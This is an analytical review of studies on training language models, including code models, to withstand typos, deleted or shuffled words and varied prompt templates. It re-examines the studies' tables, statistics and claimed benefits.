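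In Liu and colleagues' example, the original task is to check whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. The altered description says to check that "any two numbers are closer together", which could mean that every pair must be closer than the threshold. An example in the prompt rules this out, because the answer is True for a list containing both 1.0 and 5.0, with a threshold of 0.3. A model can therefore still work out the task, but only by using the example.

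### The 33 training sets

The training data and method come from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024). Liu and colleagues used only the ordinary coding part of that data, which has 30,087 instructions with reference answers, over half of them in Python. They perturbed the instructions but not the answers. Each perturbed instruction replaced its original, whereas augmentation usually adds a copy, so the training set stayed the same size. The perturbed share was 100% except in the experiments on share and size.

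| Training data | Sets per model |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1 |
| One kind of perturbation | 9 |
| The three kinds at one level | 3 |
| All nine kinds | 1 |
| Perturbed shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, three random draws each | 15 |
| A quarter, half, double and triple the original size | 4 |

Training on typos could teach a model to write them. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict whole programs, including their descriptions, so it avoids this problem by leaving unnatural changes, such as typos and useless lines of code, out of the loss. He and colleagues' method computes the loss only on the answer, so the model reads the misspelt instruction but doesn't learn to produce it.

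### Separating fine-tuning from perturbation

These are the average results on HumanEval. The models in the last row trained on all nine kinds of perturbation, and the perturbed test also mixes the three levels.

| Fine-tuning data | Clean pass@1 | Perturbed pass@1 | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Clean | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| Perturbed | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

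Fine-tuning on clean data cut relative degradation by 65 percentage points, and fine-tuning on perturbed data instead cut it by less than 5 points more. A developer who compared only the original model with the one fine-tuned on perturbed data would attribute to the perturbations a gain that came almost entirely from ordinary fine-tuning.

Even the last 5 points partly reflect a lower clean score. Training on perturbed data raised the average score on perturbed tasks by only half a point, less than one task in 161, and lowered the clean score by a full point. Either change reduces relative degradation. If the clean score had stayed at 30.9% while the perturbed score rose to 26.8%, the gap between the two averages would have shrunk from about 15% of the clean score to 13%. It actually shrank to 10%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from doing worse on clean tasks.

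The individual models differ considerably.

| Model | Perturbed pass@1, clean training | Perturbed pass@1, perturbed training | Relative degradation, clean training | Relative degradation, perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 17.9% | 17.7% | 15.96% | 12.38% |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 23.6% | 23.8% | 6.72% | 2.06% |
| CodeGen-2B | 14.3% | 14.7% | −3.62% | −3.52% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 25.4% | 29.3% | 28.25% | 11.21% |
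| CodeLlama-7B, half precision | 31.3% | 33.0% | 17.41% | 12.00% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 45.2% | 42.4% | 12.23% | 15.20% |

After perturbed training, StarCoderBase-1B solved slightly fewer perturbed tasks, but its relative degradation improved because its clean score fell from 21.3% to 20.2%. CodeLlama improved most clearly, but its two rows are the same model, which Liu and colleagues ran at two levels of numerical precision. Without those rows, the average score on perturbed tasks is 24.7% with perturbed training, compared with 25.3% with clean training.

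DeepSeek-Coder was the only model that didn't become more robust. Perturbed training lowered its score on perturbed tasks by 2.8 points and its clean score by 1.5, and its relative degradation rose. It was also by far the best of the six at programming, so perturbed training may help weaker models more, but one model isn't enough to establish that. All six are also small by current standards, at 1 to 7 billion parameters. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) treats altered prompts as a problem for a larger code model too, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. Its method doesn't need clean copies of the prompts. The model first cleans up a noisy prompt, then trains on the noisy version using its answers to the cleaned one as targets.

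### Why the untuned models did so badly

The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% among the untuned models is surprisingly large. An earlier study, *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025), tested the untuned CodeGen-2B on the same nine kinds of perturbation. The model's clean score on HumanEval was roughly 14% in both studies. Its relative degradation was between −9% and 9% for every kind of perturbation in the 2025 study, but 67% in the 2026 study.

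Something other than the perturbations probably differed between the two set-ups. CodeLlama solved 9 of 164 clean tasks (5.5%) in 2025, compared with 28.7% in 2026. In another 2025 test, where the model had to finish half-written functions, changing the indentation raised CodeLlama's score from 18.9% to 56.1%. The layout of a prompt can evidently make an untuned model fail a task it is able to solve.

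Romanou and colleagues found another cause of failure on HumanEval. When they altered words in the prompt, models copied the altered words into their code, which then didn't run. Fine-tuning on thousands of working programs could plausibly prevent this, whether or not the instructions contain errors. Liu and colleagues' check of code quality is consistent with that explanation. They found eight syntax errors in a sample of CodeGen-2B's programs before fine-tuning, and none after fine-tuning on either kind of training data.

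The 78.2% figure is a doubtful measure of how much typos and synonyms hurt an untuned model's performance. The comparison between clean and perturbed training data is more reliable, because both groups of models were fine-tuned before being evaluated on the same tests.

### One level of perturbation or all three

Liu and colleagues report how StarCoderBase-1B models trained on one level performed on the others. Each cell gives pass@1, with relative degradation in brackets.

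| Test | Clean training | Character training | Word training | Sentence training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character | 14.3 (33%) | 15.6 (13%) | 14.5 (15%) | 15.2 (27%) | 16.6 (18%) |
| Word | 18.4 (14%) | 15.2 (15%) | 16.5 (4%) | 17.6 (15%) | 18.5 (8%) |
| Sentence | 18.9 (11%) | 16.6 (7%) | 16.8 (2%) | 20.0 (3%) | 19.2 (5%) |
| Mixed | 17.9 (16%) | 14.5 (19%) | 15.0 (12%) | 17.5 (15%) | 17.7 (12%) |

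The model trained on the mixture produced the most correct programs under character and word perturbations. The sentence specialist produced the most under sentence perturbations, and the model with clean training narrowly led on the mixed test. The mixture model never had the lowest relative degradation. The character specialist degraded least on character perturbations, and the word specialist degraded least on the other three tests, though only by a tenth of a point on the mixed one.

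The word specialist's low figures are mainly due to its clean score of 17.1%, the worst of the fine-tuned models, which left little room for a drop. The mixture is the better choice for producing working code, since it solved more tasks than the word specialist on all five tests. Its advantage over the model trained on clean data is much less secure. It scored 2.3 points higher on character perturbations, almost the same on word and sentence perturbations, and slightly lower on the mixed test.

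This experiment is close to the controlled test of diversity that the work on prompt search lacked. It varied the number of kinds of perturbation while keeping the number of examples and the perturbed share fixed, although a mixture necessarily has fewer examples of each kind. Greater diversity did no obvious harm. On the character-perturbation test, the model trained on the mixture even beat the one trained with only character perturbations, 16.6% to 15.6%, though many of the mixture's examples had no character perturbations.

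Performance on clean tasks didn't consistently rise or fall with the number of perturbation kinds either. StarCoderBase-1B scored between 18.5% and 19.6% on clean tasks after training on a single kind of character perturbation, 17.9% after training on all three character kinds, and 20.2% after training on all nine kinds. The choice of perturbations seems to matter more than the number, though a one-point difference is fewer than two tasks.

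Training on a particular error didn't always help with that error. On descriptions with swapped letters, the model trained on swapped letters scored 16.8%, while the model trained on clean descriptions scored 18.7%. The clean model also scored higher on typing errors. The models trained on character errors did better only on changed capitals, scoring 16.0% to 16.3% against the clean model's 14.8%.

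Across all six models, Liu and colleagues found the largest reductions in relative degradation after character and mixed training, and no reliable reduction after sentence training. There may be more room for improvement with typos. *Code Roulette* (2025), which measures how much a model's code changes when its prompt does, reports that typos change the code far more than synonyms or paraphrases do. With very heavy typing errors, similarity to the original code fell to about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical. With synonyms, similarity for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash never fell below 0.6.

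The statistical support for these comparisons is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences within pairs of results, here with clean and perturbed training. They didn't correct for running several tests because, they argued, all of them addressed the same hypothesis, though they had applied such a correction in 2025. When they grouped results by the perturbation in the test set, all four p-values were below the usual threshold of 0.05, but if each is multiplied by four, the simplest correction, only the character result stays below it. When the results are grouped by training data instead, the character, word and mixed results all stay below 0.05 after the correction.

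The p-value reported for the character result in the first group, $3.2 \times 10^{-10}$, is impossible because the smallest possible value with 24 pairs is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. The reported test statistic corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.0007. That is still significant, but the 24 pairs are not independent observations because they come from only six models, one of them counted twice. On the mixed test alone, with one pair per model, no kind of perturbed training showed a significant benefit.

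### How much of the data to perturb

Liu and colleagues next varied the share of perturbed examples from 0% to 100%, keeping the training set at 30,087 examples. They report the best balance between robustness and clean accuracy at 50% to 70%. Below 30%, models gained less robustness. At 90% and above, clean accuracy fell, and they write in one passage that robustness improved further and in another that it levelled off. CodeGen-2B's results changed little beyond 50%. The results didn't follow a smooth curve, partly because each random draw contained a different mix of perturbations.

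Raising the share of perturbed task descriptions from 0% to 100% lowered clean pass@1 by less than 5 points in every model, and by only 1 point on average. These differences are too small to identify an ideal share precisely, and the best share for a code model may not suit general instruction tuning.

The size of the benefit is also unclear. For CodeLlama-7B with 70% of its training instructions perturbed, Liu and colleagues give the reduction in relative degradation as 19.62% in one place and as up to 20 percentage points in another. If degradation started at 28.25%, a reduction of 19.62 percentage points would leave 8.6%, while a proportional reduction of 19.62% would leave 22.7%. The first reading is more plausible because the same model's degradation was 11.21% when all its training instructions were perturbed.

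In this design, each perturbed example replaces a clean one, so a high share could lower clean accuracy either because the model sees more noise or because it sees fewer clean instructions. Zhang and colleagues avoided this trade-off by adding perturbed copies to each batch and keeping all the originals. They also masked typos and used a form of consistency training, and the combination beat plain augmentation by replacement. It raised the average score of CodeGen models from 14.8% to 21.7% on a strict measure that counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds under several random versions of a perturbation.

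Their perturbations also included changes to the code itself, which Liu and colleagues left out. If a perturbation renames the variable `i` to `b` in a half-written function, the completion must also use `b`, so training on the original completion would teach the model to write broken code.

### Dataset size and the dilution explanation

In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the perturbed share at 60% and changed the size of the training set. They chose 60% as the best balance, although they hadn't tested that share before. Doubling the set to 60,174 examples reduced relative degradation by 25% to 35% in four of the six models, with little change in clean accuracy. Tripling it brought little or no further gain, except in CodeGen-2B, and slightly lowered pass@1 in some models. Cutting the set to a half or a quarter of its original size lowered clean accuracy by 15% to 25% on average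 and raised relative degradation by 20% to 40%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the disappointing result at triple size to "a signal-to-noise dilution effect". They argue that as the dataset grows, informative perturbations make up less of it, and the model sees more examples that are redundant or too easy. The share of perturbed examples stayed at 60%, so it can't have been diluted. The explanation therefore depends on the extra perturbed examples being less useful than the earlier ones, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how useful or redundant any of them were.

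Redundancy is still plausible. The source data contains only 30,087 instructions, so unless new ones came from elsewhere, the larger sets must repeat the same tasks. A triple-size set with a 60% perturbed share needs 36,104 clean examples, more than the source contains, so some must appear at least twice. Most of the models were also trained on their data for two epochs. If that held at every size, tripling the data tripled the number of weight updates, and the model may have begun to memorise answers. Training on the smaller sets for the same number of updates would help distinguish too much training from a lack of useful examples.

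The explanation concerns too many examples, so it doesn't support Shi and colleagues' claim that too many kinds of perturbation spoil a prompt. Liu and colleagues advise developers to make their perturbed data more diverse before making it larger, and they attribute the small sets' poor results to too little diversity. But a quarter-size set would still contain about 4,500 perturbed examples, or 500 of each kind if the nine kinds were equally common. Since all nine kinds could still be present, too little training explains the results at least as well. The comparison of mixed and single-level training is better evidence for their advice. The model trained on the mixture solved more tasks on every test than the models trained only on character-level or word-level perturbations, though it only matched the sentence-level model overall.

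## Instruction tuning on noisy instructions

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text. Instruction tuning then teaches it to do what a user asks by training it on thousands of requests with good responses. The requests in these datasets are mostly tidy, but real users' requests often aren't. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) damaged the instructions in the training data and tested whether this made models better at following damaged instructions.

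Most effects were tiny. The clearest benefit came in one small model on one benchmark, where the noise mostly restored robustness that tuning on clean instructions had removed.

### Six ways to alter an instruction

Alajrami and colleagues combined three public datasets into 122,806 examples. Each has an instruction and a response, and many also have a text to work on. They altered only the instruction, in one of six ways. The two deletion examples below are invented to fit their rules, and the others come from the paper.

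| Change | Instruction |
|---|---|
| None | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form. |
| Common function words deleted | Rewrite given paragraph shorter, easier understand form. |
| A quarter of the words deleted | Rewrite the given in a shorter, easier form. |
| A quarter of the words shuffled | Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier, the to understand form. |
| A quarter of the words replaced | Rewrite the previous paragraph in a new, easier to understand it. |
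| Extra words inserted | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter form, easier than to understand form better. |
| A quarter of the words misspelt | Rewrite the givdn paragraphu in a shorter, easier to understand frm. |

Some of these changes alter the meaning of the instruction, so they are not perturbations in the strict sense. With its words replaced, the example instruction is no longer to shorten a paragraph, but its training response is still the shortened paragraph. The same problem occurs in the tests, where one question is about which sentence has the correct adjective order. After tuning on altered instructions only, Llama 70B answered correctly when the question contained "sntnc" and "adjectivee". It answered wrongly when "following" replaced "correct", but that change left the question without a clear answer.

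The share of perturbed instructions was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, divided equally among the six kinds of change. Altered instructions replaced their originals, so the number of examples stayed the same. The main experiment therefore varied how much of the data was noisy but not how diverse the noise was. Alajrami and colleagues used LoRA, or a more memory-efficient version of it, to tune Qwen-2.5 (7B and 72B) and Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B) for one pass through the data.

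### Restored robustness in one model

The table gives scores when every test instruction is altered. BBH is a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, which the models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, given here with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | Model | Untuned | Clean tuning | 50% share | 100% share |
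|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, with reasoning | Qwen 7B | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| | Llama 8B | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| | Llama 70B | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| | Qwen 72B | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| BBH, direct | Qwen 7B | 14.5 | 43.2 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| | Llama 8B | 40.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 41.2 |
| | Llama 70B | 51.3 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| | Qwen 72B | 15.8 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
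| MMLU | Qwen 7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| | Llama 8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| | Llama 70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| | Qwen 72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 80.6 |

In the first row, clean tuning lowered Qwen 7B's score on perturbed BBH questions by 4.3 points, and perturbing half of the tuning instructions recovered 4.2 of them. All three versions scored about 67 on unaltered questions, so the difference is in robustness. Relative degradation was 18% before tuning, 24% after clean tuning and 18% after tuning with half the instructions perturbed. Perturbing the instructions therefore roughly preserved the model's original robustness, though a comparison of only the tuned models would suggest an improvement on it.

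Instruction tuning on clean text may make a model worse at handling untidy instructions, even though its pretraining text was full of typos and broken sentences. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions scored higher on clean text but often lost at least as many points to typos as the base models. At a typo rate of 40%, the tuned Gemma models' scores on school mathematics fell from about 48 to 33, although the typos left all numbers intact. These results fit the explanation but don't settle it, because a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose.

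The direct BBH results support the opposite conclusion. Clean tuning raised Qwen 7B from 14.5 to 43.2 on altered questions, and adding noise to the instructions gave no further improvement. The untuned Qwen 72B scored only 26.4 on unaltered questions, well below the much smaller Llama 8B, probably because it did not give its answers in the expected form. Clean tuning would fix that, as it probably did for the code models.

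Qwen 7B's 4-point recovery is probably real, but it needs repeating with new training runs. Alajrami and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, but these are mostly zero on unaltered questions, so the runs seem to have repeated only the testing, not the training. Llama 8B's score on unaltered BBH questions varied between 62.7 and 66.2 with no pattern as the perturbed share rose, which suggests that differences of around 3 points can arise without any steady effect of noise. Qwen 7B's gain is a little larger than that, and its score rose steadily from 50.6 to 52.4 to 54.8 as the share went from 0% to 50%.

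Qwen 7B did best on this test at shares of 50% and 75%, close to the 50–70% that Liu and colleagues found best for code models. The other three models had no clear best share.

### The larger models

Neither of the larger models follows Qwen 7B's pattern. Tuning on clean instructions made both better on altered BBH questions, so there was no lost robustness to restore. Adding noise to the instructions then changed Qwen 72B's scores by less than half a point on every test in the table.

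Tuning Llama 70B only on altered instructions raised its score on altered MMLU questions by 1.4 points over clean tuning, and its score on unaltered questions by 0.5. On direct BBH, the gains were 1.7 and 0.8 points. The model therefore became slightly better overall and perhaps slightly more robust. Altering a smaller share of the instructions barely helped it on MMLU. The other three models gained at most half a point on altered MMLU questions.

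The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contain an apparent error. With written reasoning, the untuned Qwen 7B scored 79.9% on unaltered problems and 42.7% when all were altered, but only 12.5% when a quarter were altered. The score on a mixed set should fall between the first two. The scores with a quarter, half and three quarters altered (12.5%, 22.9% and 33.0%) are close to those fractions of 42.7%, as they would be if nearly all the unaltered problems in the mixed sets were counted as wrong. The other models' scores follow the same pattern.

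If the fully altered set is sound, noise added 0.5 to 1.3 points for three models there. For Llama 8B, clean tuning lowered the score from 30.5% to 28.1%, and fully noisy tuning didn't recover the loss, leaving the score at 27.8%.

### Scrambled instructions and wrong answers

The noise did surprisingly little harm. In a separate experiment, Alajrami and colleagues tuned Llama 8B on 52,002 examples with all the words in every instruction shuffled. On unaltered tests, the model scored 62.3 on BBH and 58.0 on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 after tuning on the original instructions. Both differences are within the likely error, but neither suggests damage.

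They suggest that the model can often infer the task from the accompanying text. A shuffled instruction also keeps all its words, and "shorter", "paragraph" and "rewrite" are informative in any order. They further propose that noise acts as regularisation by discouraging a model from fitting the exact wording of its training data. If so, results should also improve on unfamiliar kinds of noise, but the altered tests didn't check this because they used the same six kinds as the training data.

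The tuning was also light. Each weight update used at least 128 examples, so one pass through the data took at most about 960 updates. Heavier training on scrambled instructions might do more harm or more good.

Wrong answers in the training data do much more damage than typos or grammatical errors in the inputs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares them by fine-tuning GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Between 20% and 40% of the training examples had a wrong answer, typos in about a tenth of the input words, or grammatical errors such as "is" for "are". With wrong answers in 40% of the examples, Qwen2's accuracy on sentiment fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. When 40% had typos instead, its accuracy was 94.2%, and when 40% had grammatical errors, it was 94.3%. On question answering, the typos raised Qwen2's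 score slightly, from 68.0 to 69.6.

All of those tests used clean inputs, so they didn't measure whether the models became more robust. They show that developers can usually add typos without losing much performance on clean inputs, as long as the answers remain correct. Many of the altered instructions in the study by Alajrami and colleagues probably met that condition, because they were merely vague and the original response was still a reasonable answer.

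### Continued training on noisy text

Accuracy misses changes in a model's output that don't alter its final answer. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, instead measured how far noise shifts the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token (the word or piece of a word that comes next). Let $P$ be these probabilities after the clean text, $Q$ the probabilities after the noisy text, and $M$ their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

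$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}.$$

The divergence is 0 if noise changes nothing and about 0.69 if the two sets of likely tokens don't overlap. With only two possible tokens, a fall in the first one's probability from 87% to 13% would give a divergence of about 0.30, and a fall from 78% to 22% about 0.17.

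Tao and colleagues continued training several models on noisy text, adjusting only the upper layers. They then tested the models on inputs with a tenth of the characters replaced at random or a tenth of the words dropped.

| Further training | Shift under character noise | Shift under word noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| On text with character noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| On text with dropped words | 0.17 | 0.15 |

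The outputs became much steadier under character noise but hardly any steadier under word noise. Oddly, training on dropped words helped with character noise as much as training on character noise did. Perhaps both kinds of noise teach a model to rely on more of the context. But the baseline models had no further training, so some of the gain could come from the extra training itself. The averages also cover different numbers of models, nine for character noise and six for dropped words.

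A smaller shift doesn't always mean a better model. In one attempt, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on noisy text, which improved the noise measure, but task accuracy fell to nearly zero. A lower learning rate preserved accuracy on clean text, but accuracy under noise rose only 5 to 8 points on sentiment classification.

They also tested accuracy directly, by fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models to classify news items (AG News) and film reviews (SST-2). Each cell gives accuracy after standard fine-tuning, then after fine-tuning with character noise in some of the inputs.

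| Model and task | Clean | 10% of characters replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news | 67 / 68 | 67 / 69 | 46 / 59 |
| 1.5B, reviews | 90 / 87 | 79 / 77 | 57 / 62 |
| 7B, news | 76 / 72 | 76 / 73 | 61 / 66 |
| 7B, reviews | 91 / 91 | 83 / 88 | 55 / 74 |

Training on noisy instructions helped in all four cases when 30% of characters were wrong, but at that rate only about one five-letter word in six is left intact. At 10%, it helped in two cases and hurt in two. Clean accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points in two of the four cases, although Tao and colleagues describe it as preserved.

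In one of their experiments, training on more diverse noise did no harm. They trained sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, on either character noise alone or a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise. The mixture protected against character noise at least as well as training on character noise alone, and the models trained on it also stayed robust to dropped words.

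### Why character noise matters

Like Zhu and colleagues, Tao and colleagues trace the damage from character noise to tokenisation. The tokeniser splits a misspelt word into fragments, whereas dropping a word leaves the other tokens unchanged. In their measurements, one character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and one dropped word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

They also report that character noise disturbs the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word noise at the same rate. Much of this gap arises because the same rate of character noise affects more words. If each character has a 10% chance of being replaced, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing an error, whereas word noise at 10% affects only one word in ten.

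Better evidence comes from a model that reads single characters, so it has no larger tokens to break. Tao and colleagues gave it the same training as three ordinary models. With 10% character noise, the character-level model kept 70% of its clean performance at judging how similar two sentences are, while the others kept 49% to 55%. Under word noise, all four did about equally well.

In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared BERT, an older text model, with a model that reads text as an image. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT processed about 30% more tokens and lost 20% to 24% of its clean accuracy. The image-based model lost 3.5% to 7.2%, and its input stayed about the same length. However, the two models also differ in architecture and training, and the image-based one was harder to fine-tune.

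In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) isolated the tokeniser's effect more carefully by training 14 models with the same architecture, starting weights and mix of training data, but different tokenisers. The models lost between 10% and 19% of their accuracy, 15% on average, when the English text contained noise such as typos, scanning errors and bad spacing. A model that reads raw bytes, and so avoids the fragments, lost 14%, but it lost only 4% on ordinary spelling and grammar mistakes, where the average was 11%. The choice of tokeniser matters, but smaller units don't protect against every kind of noise.

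Training may also help more with fragmented words than with deleted ones. A model can learn that an unusual sequence of pieces stands for a familiar word, but no training can recover a deleted word that the context doesn't imply. This might partly explain Alajrami and colleagues' small gains, since only a sixth of their altered test instructions contained misspellings. If noisy tuning raised accuracy on misspelled instructions by 3 points and did nothing for the other five kinds of alteration, the average would rise by half a point, about as much as most of their models gained on MMLU.

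## Training on many wordings of the same task

A developer can train a model on several wordings of each task instead of adding typos or deleting words. They then have to decide how many wordings to use and how to arrange them in batches, the groups of examples that each determine one update of the model's weights.

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several training arrangements on the same models and data. Training on many wordings usually beat training on one, but the choice of arrangement made little difference to average scores, and every model stayed sensitive to wording.

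### Four ways to fill a batch

The wordings were hand-written templates from PromptSource, a public collection. One test dataset, COPA, contains questions about causes and effects, such as why someone can't see a cinema screen. The options are that a couple behind was whispering and that a tall person was sitting in front. One template includes "What's the best option?", and another begins "Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative." Some templates also change the layout or the words of the expected answer.

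Suppose a task has 12 examples and four templates, which makes 48 prompts, and each batch holds 12. The four methods would fill a batch as follows.

| Method | One batch contains |
|---|---|
| Single | 12 examples in one template (the other three templates never appear in training) |
| Shuffled | 12 of the 48 prompts, drawn at random |
| One-at-a-time | 12 examples in one template, followed by batches of the same examples in each other template |
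| All-in-one | 3 examples, each in all four templates |

The last three methods use the same 48 prompts, so the wordings are equally diverse across training, and only the mix within a batch differs. All-in-one batches also contain fewer distinct examples (3 instead of 12), which could affect the results.

One-at-a-time training may not have kept all the templates separate. Sadrieh (2026) pooled several batches from different datasets in each update in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the same project. If the later paper did the same, its one-at-a-time updates separated only templates for the same task and still mixed templates from different tasks.

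Sadrieh and Štefánik trained models on up to 10,240 examples from each of 48 datasets, covering tasks such as question answering, summarising and sentiment classification. The 11 test datasets used new templates and covered other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models were Qwen3 (0.6B and 8B), Llama 3.2 (1B) and Llama 3.1 (8B), none of which had been instruction-tuned. They trained all the weights of the two small models and used LoRA for the two larger ones.

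### Similar scores and a large remaining gap

The table gives Rouge-L scores, which measure the longest series of words that an output and the reference answer share in the same order. Each cell gives the average over all templates, then the score with the worst template for each dataset. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst templates as a percentage of the average score, recalculated from scores averaged over the four models. PPCL and CoIN both add a second term to the loss.

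| Method | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 51.4 / 30.8 | 63.4 / 41.6 | 47.9 / 21.0 | 63.9 / 51.9 | 56% |
| Shuffled | 55.4 / 40.6 | 66.8 / 48.5 | 53.1 / 31.0 | 64.2 / 45.8 | 45% |
| One-at-a-time | 56.3 / 44.9 | 65.3 / 46.2 | 53.4 / 36.3 | 64.5 / 49.3 | 42% |
| All-in-one | 55.6 / 45.2 | 65.5 / 46.7 | 52.4 / 37.9 | 64.8 / 46.4 | 40% |
| PPCL | 52.1 / 36.8 | 65.9 / 48.0 | 53.1 / 31.6 | 64.9 / 47.0 | 47% |
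| CoIN | 52.9 / 39.2 | 67.3 / 48.0 | 51.1 / 30.2 | 64.3 / 53.0 | 43% |

Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend one-at-a-time or shuffled training. Averaged over the four models, both score 59.9, and all-in-one scores 59.6. With the worst template, one-at-a-time does better than shuffled (44.2 against 41.5), but all-in-one does about as well as one-at-a-time (44.1).

These differences are too small to rank the methods reliably. In Sadrieh's thesis, shuffled training had a higher average than one-at-a-time training on three of the four models. Both the thesis and the paper report shuffled training of Qwen 8B on a restricted set of templates, with an average score of 59.9 in the thesis and 66.3 in the paper. That gap is larger than any gap in average score between the multi-template arrangements in either study. The paper's significance tests resample the test examples, so they don't measure how much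 the scores would vary between training runs.

On Llama 8B, every multi-template method except CoIN lowered the worst-template score. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest this model already performed well after single-template training and had little to gain. But in the thesis, shuffled training slightly raised the same model's worst-template score, from at most 50.9 with a single template to 52.3. The drop is therefore weak evidence that more wordings do harm.

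The remaining gap between the best and worst templates is reported as 40–57% of performance. The top of that range appears to come from training on a single template. With many templates the gap is 40–47%, which is still large. Chance accounts for some of this gap, because it is measured between the highest and lowest of up to 15 scores per dataset, and three of the test datasets have only 56 to 104 examples.

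The gap also depends on the scoring method. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that after shuffled training, Qwen 8B's gap was 43% of the average when it wrote an answer, but 14% when it ranked the possible answers by probability. Sadrieh attributes the similar scores under ranking to a ceiling effect, but the model ranked the right answer first only 50% of the time, and guessing would give about 42%. A model that is often close to guessing may show little sensitivity to wording because it has little accuracy to lose.

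In the thesis, the best wording for one question was often not the best for another. Sadrieh found that the gap between the best and worst templates was on average 54% smaller when measured over a whole dataset than when measured for each question. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by removing one bad template.

### Why PPCL and CoIN add so little

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, developed PPCL for voice assistants. An assistant has to recognise what a user wants, such as an alarm, and pick out details such as the time. PPCL is a form of consistency training that gives the model a clean request and a perturbed copy, and minimises

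$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{perturbed}} + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{JS}(P_{\text{clean}}, P_{\text{perturbed}}).$$

The first two terms are the ordinary losses on the two versions. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities for the two versions, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Qiang and colleagues report that PPCL recovered 59% of the performance lost to perturbations in recognising requests and 69% in picking out details. It also beat ordinary augmentation while using a tenth as many augmented examples. For templates, where no version is the clean one, Sadrieh averaged the divergence over every pair, so five templates give ten comparisons.

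CoIN, short for contrastive instruction tuning, works on the model's internal representations instead of its outputs. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that represents a prompt and its answer in the model's last layer. Let $h^+$ represent the same example in another template, and let each $h^-$ represent a different example with a different answer. One of the two $h^-$ shares the template of $h$. The added loss is

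$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoIN}} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_{h^-} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^-)/\tau}},$$

where sim is cosine similarity (1 if two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated) and $\tau$ is 0.05. If all three similarities are 0.9, the loss is 1.10. If the two similarities to the other example fall to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.24. The model therefore learns to group prompts by what they mean instead of how they look.

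PPCL and CoIN often failed to improve on one-at-a-time training, but not always. Both did worse on the small models, especially Qwen 0.6B, where PPCL's average was 4.2 points lower and CoIN's was 3.4 points lower. They did better on the larger models. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen 8B and the highest worst-template score on Llama 8B, where it beat one-at-a-time training by 3.7 points.

The two methods could use only templates that share the same expected answer, but this restriction doesn't explain their results. Shuffled training with the same restriction averaged 59.4, only half a point below shuffled training on all templates. Poor tuning could explain some of the shortfall, since Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the weight of PPCL's extra term on only the two small models and didn't tune CoIN's at all.

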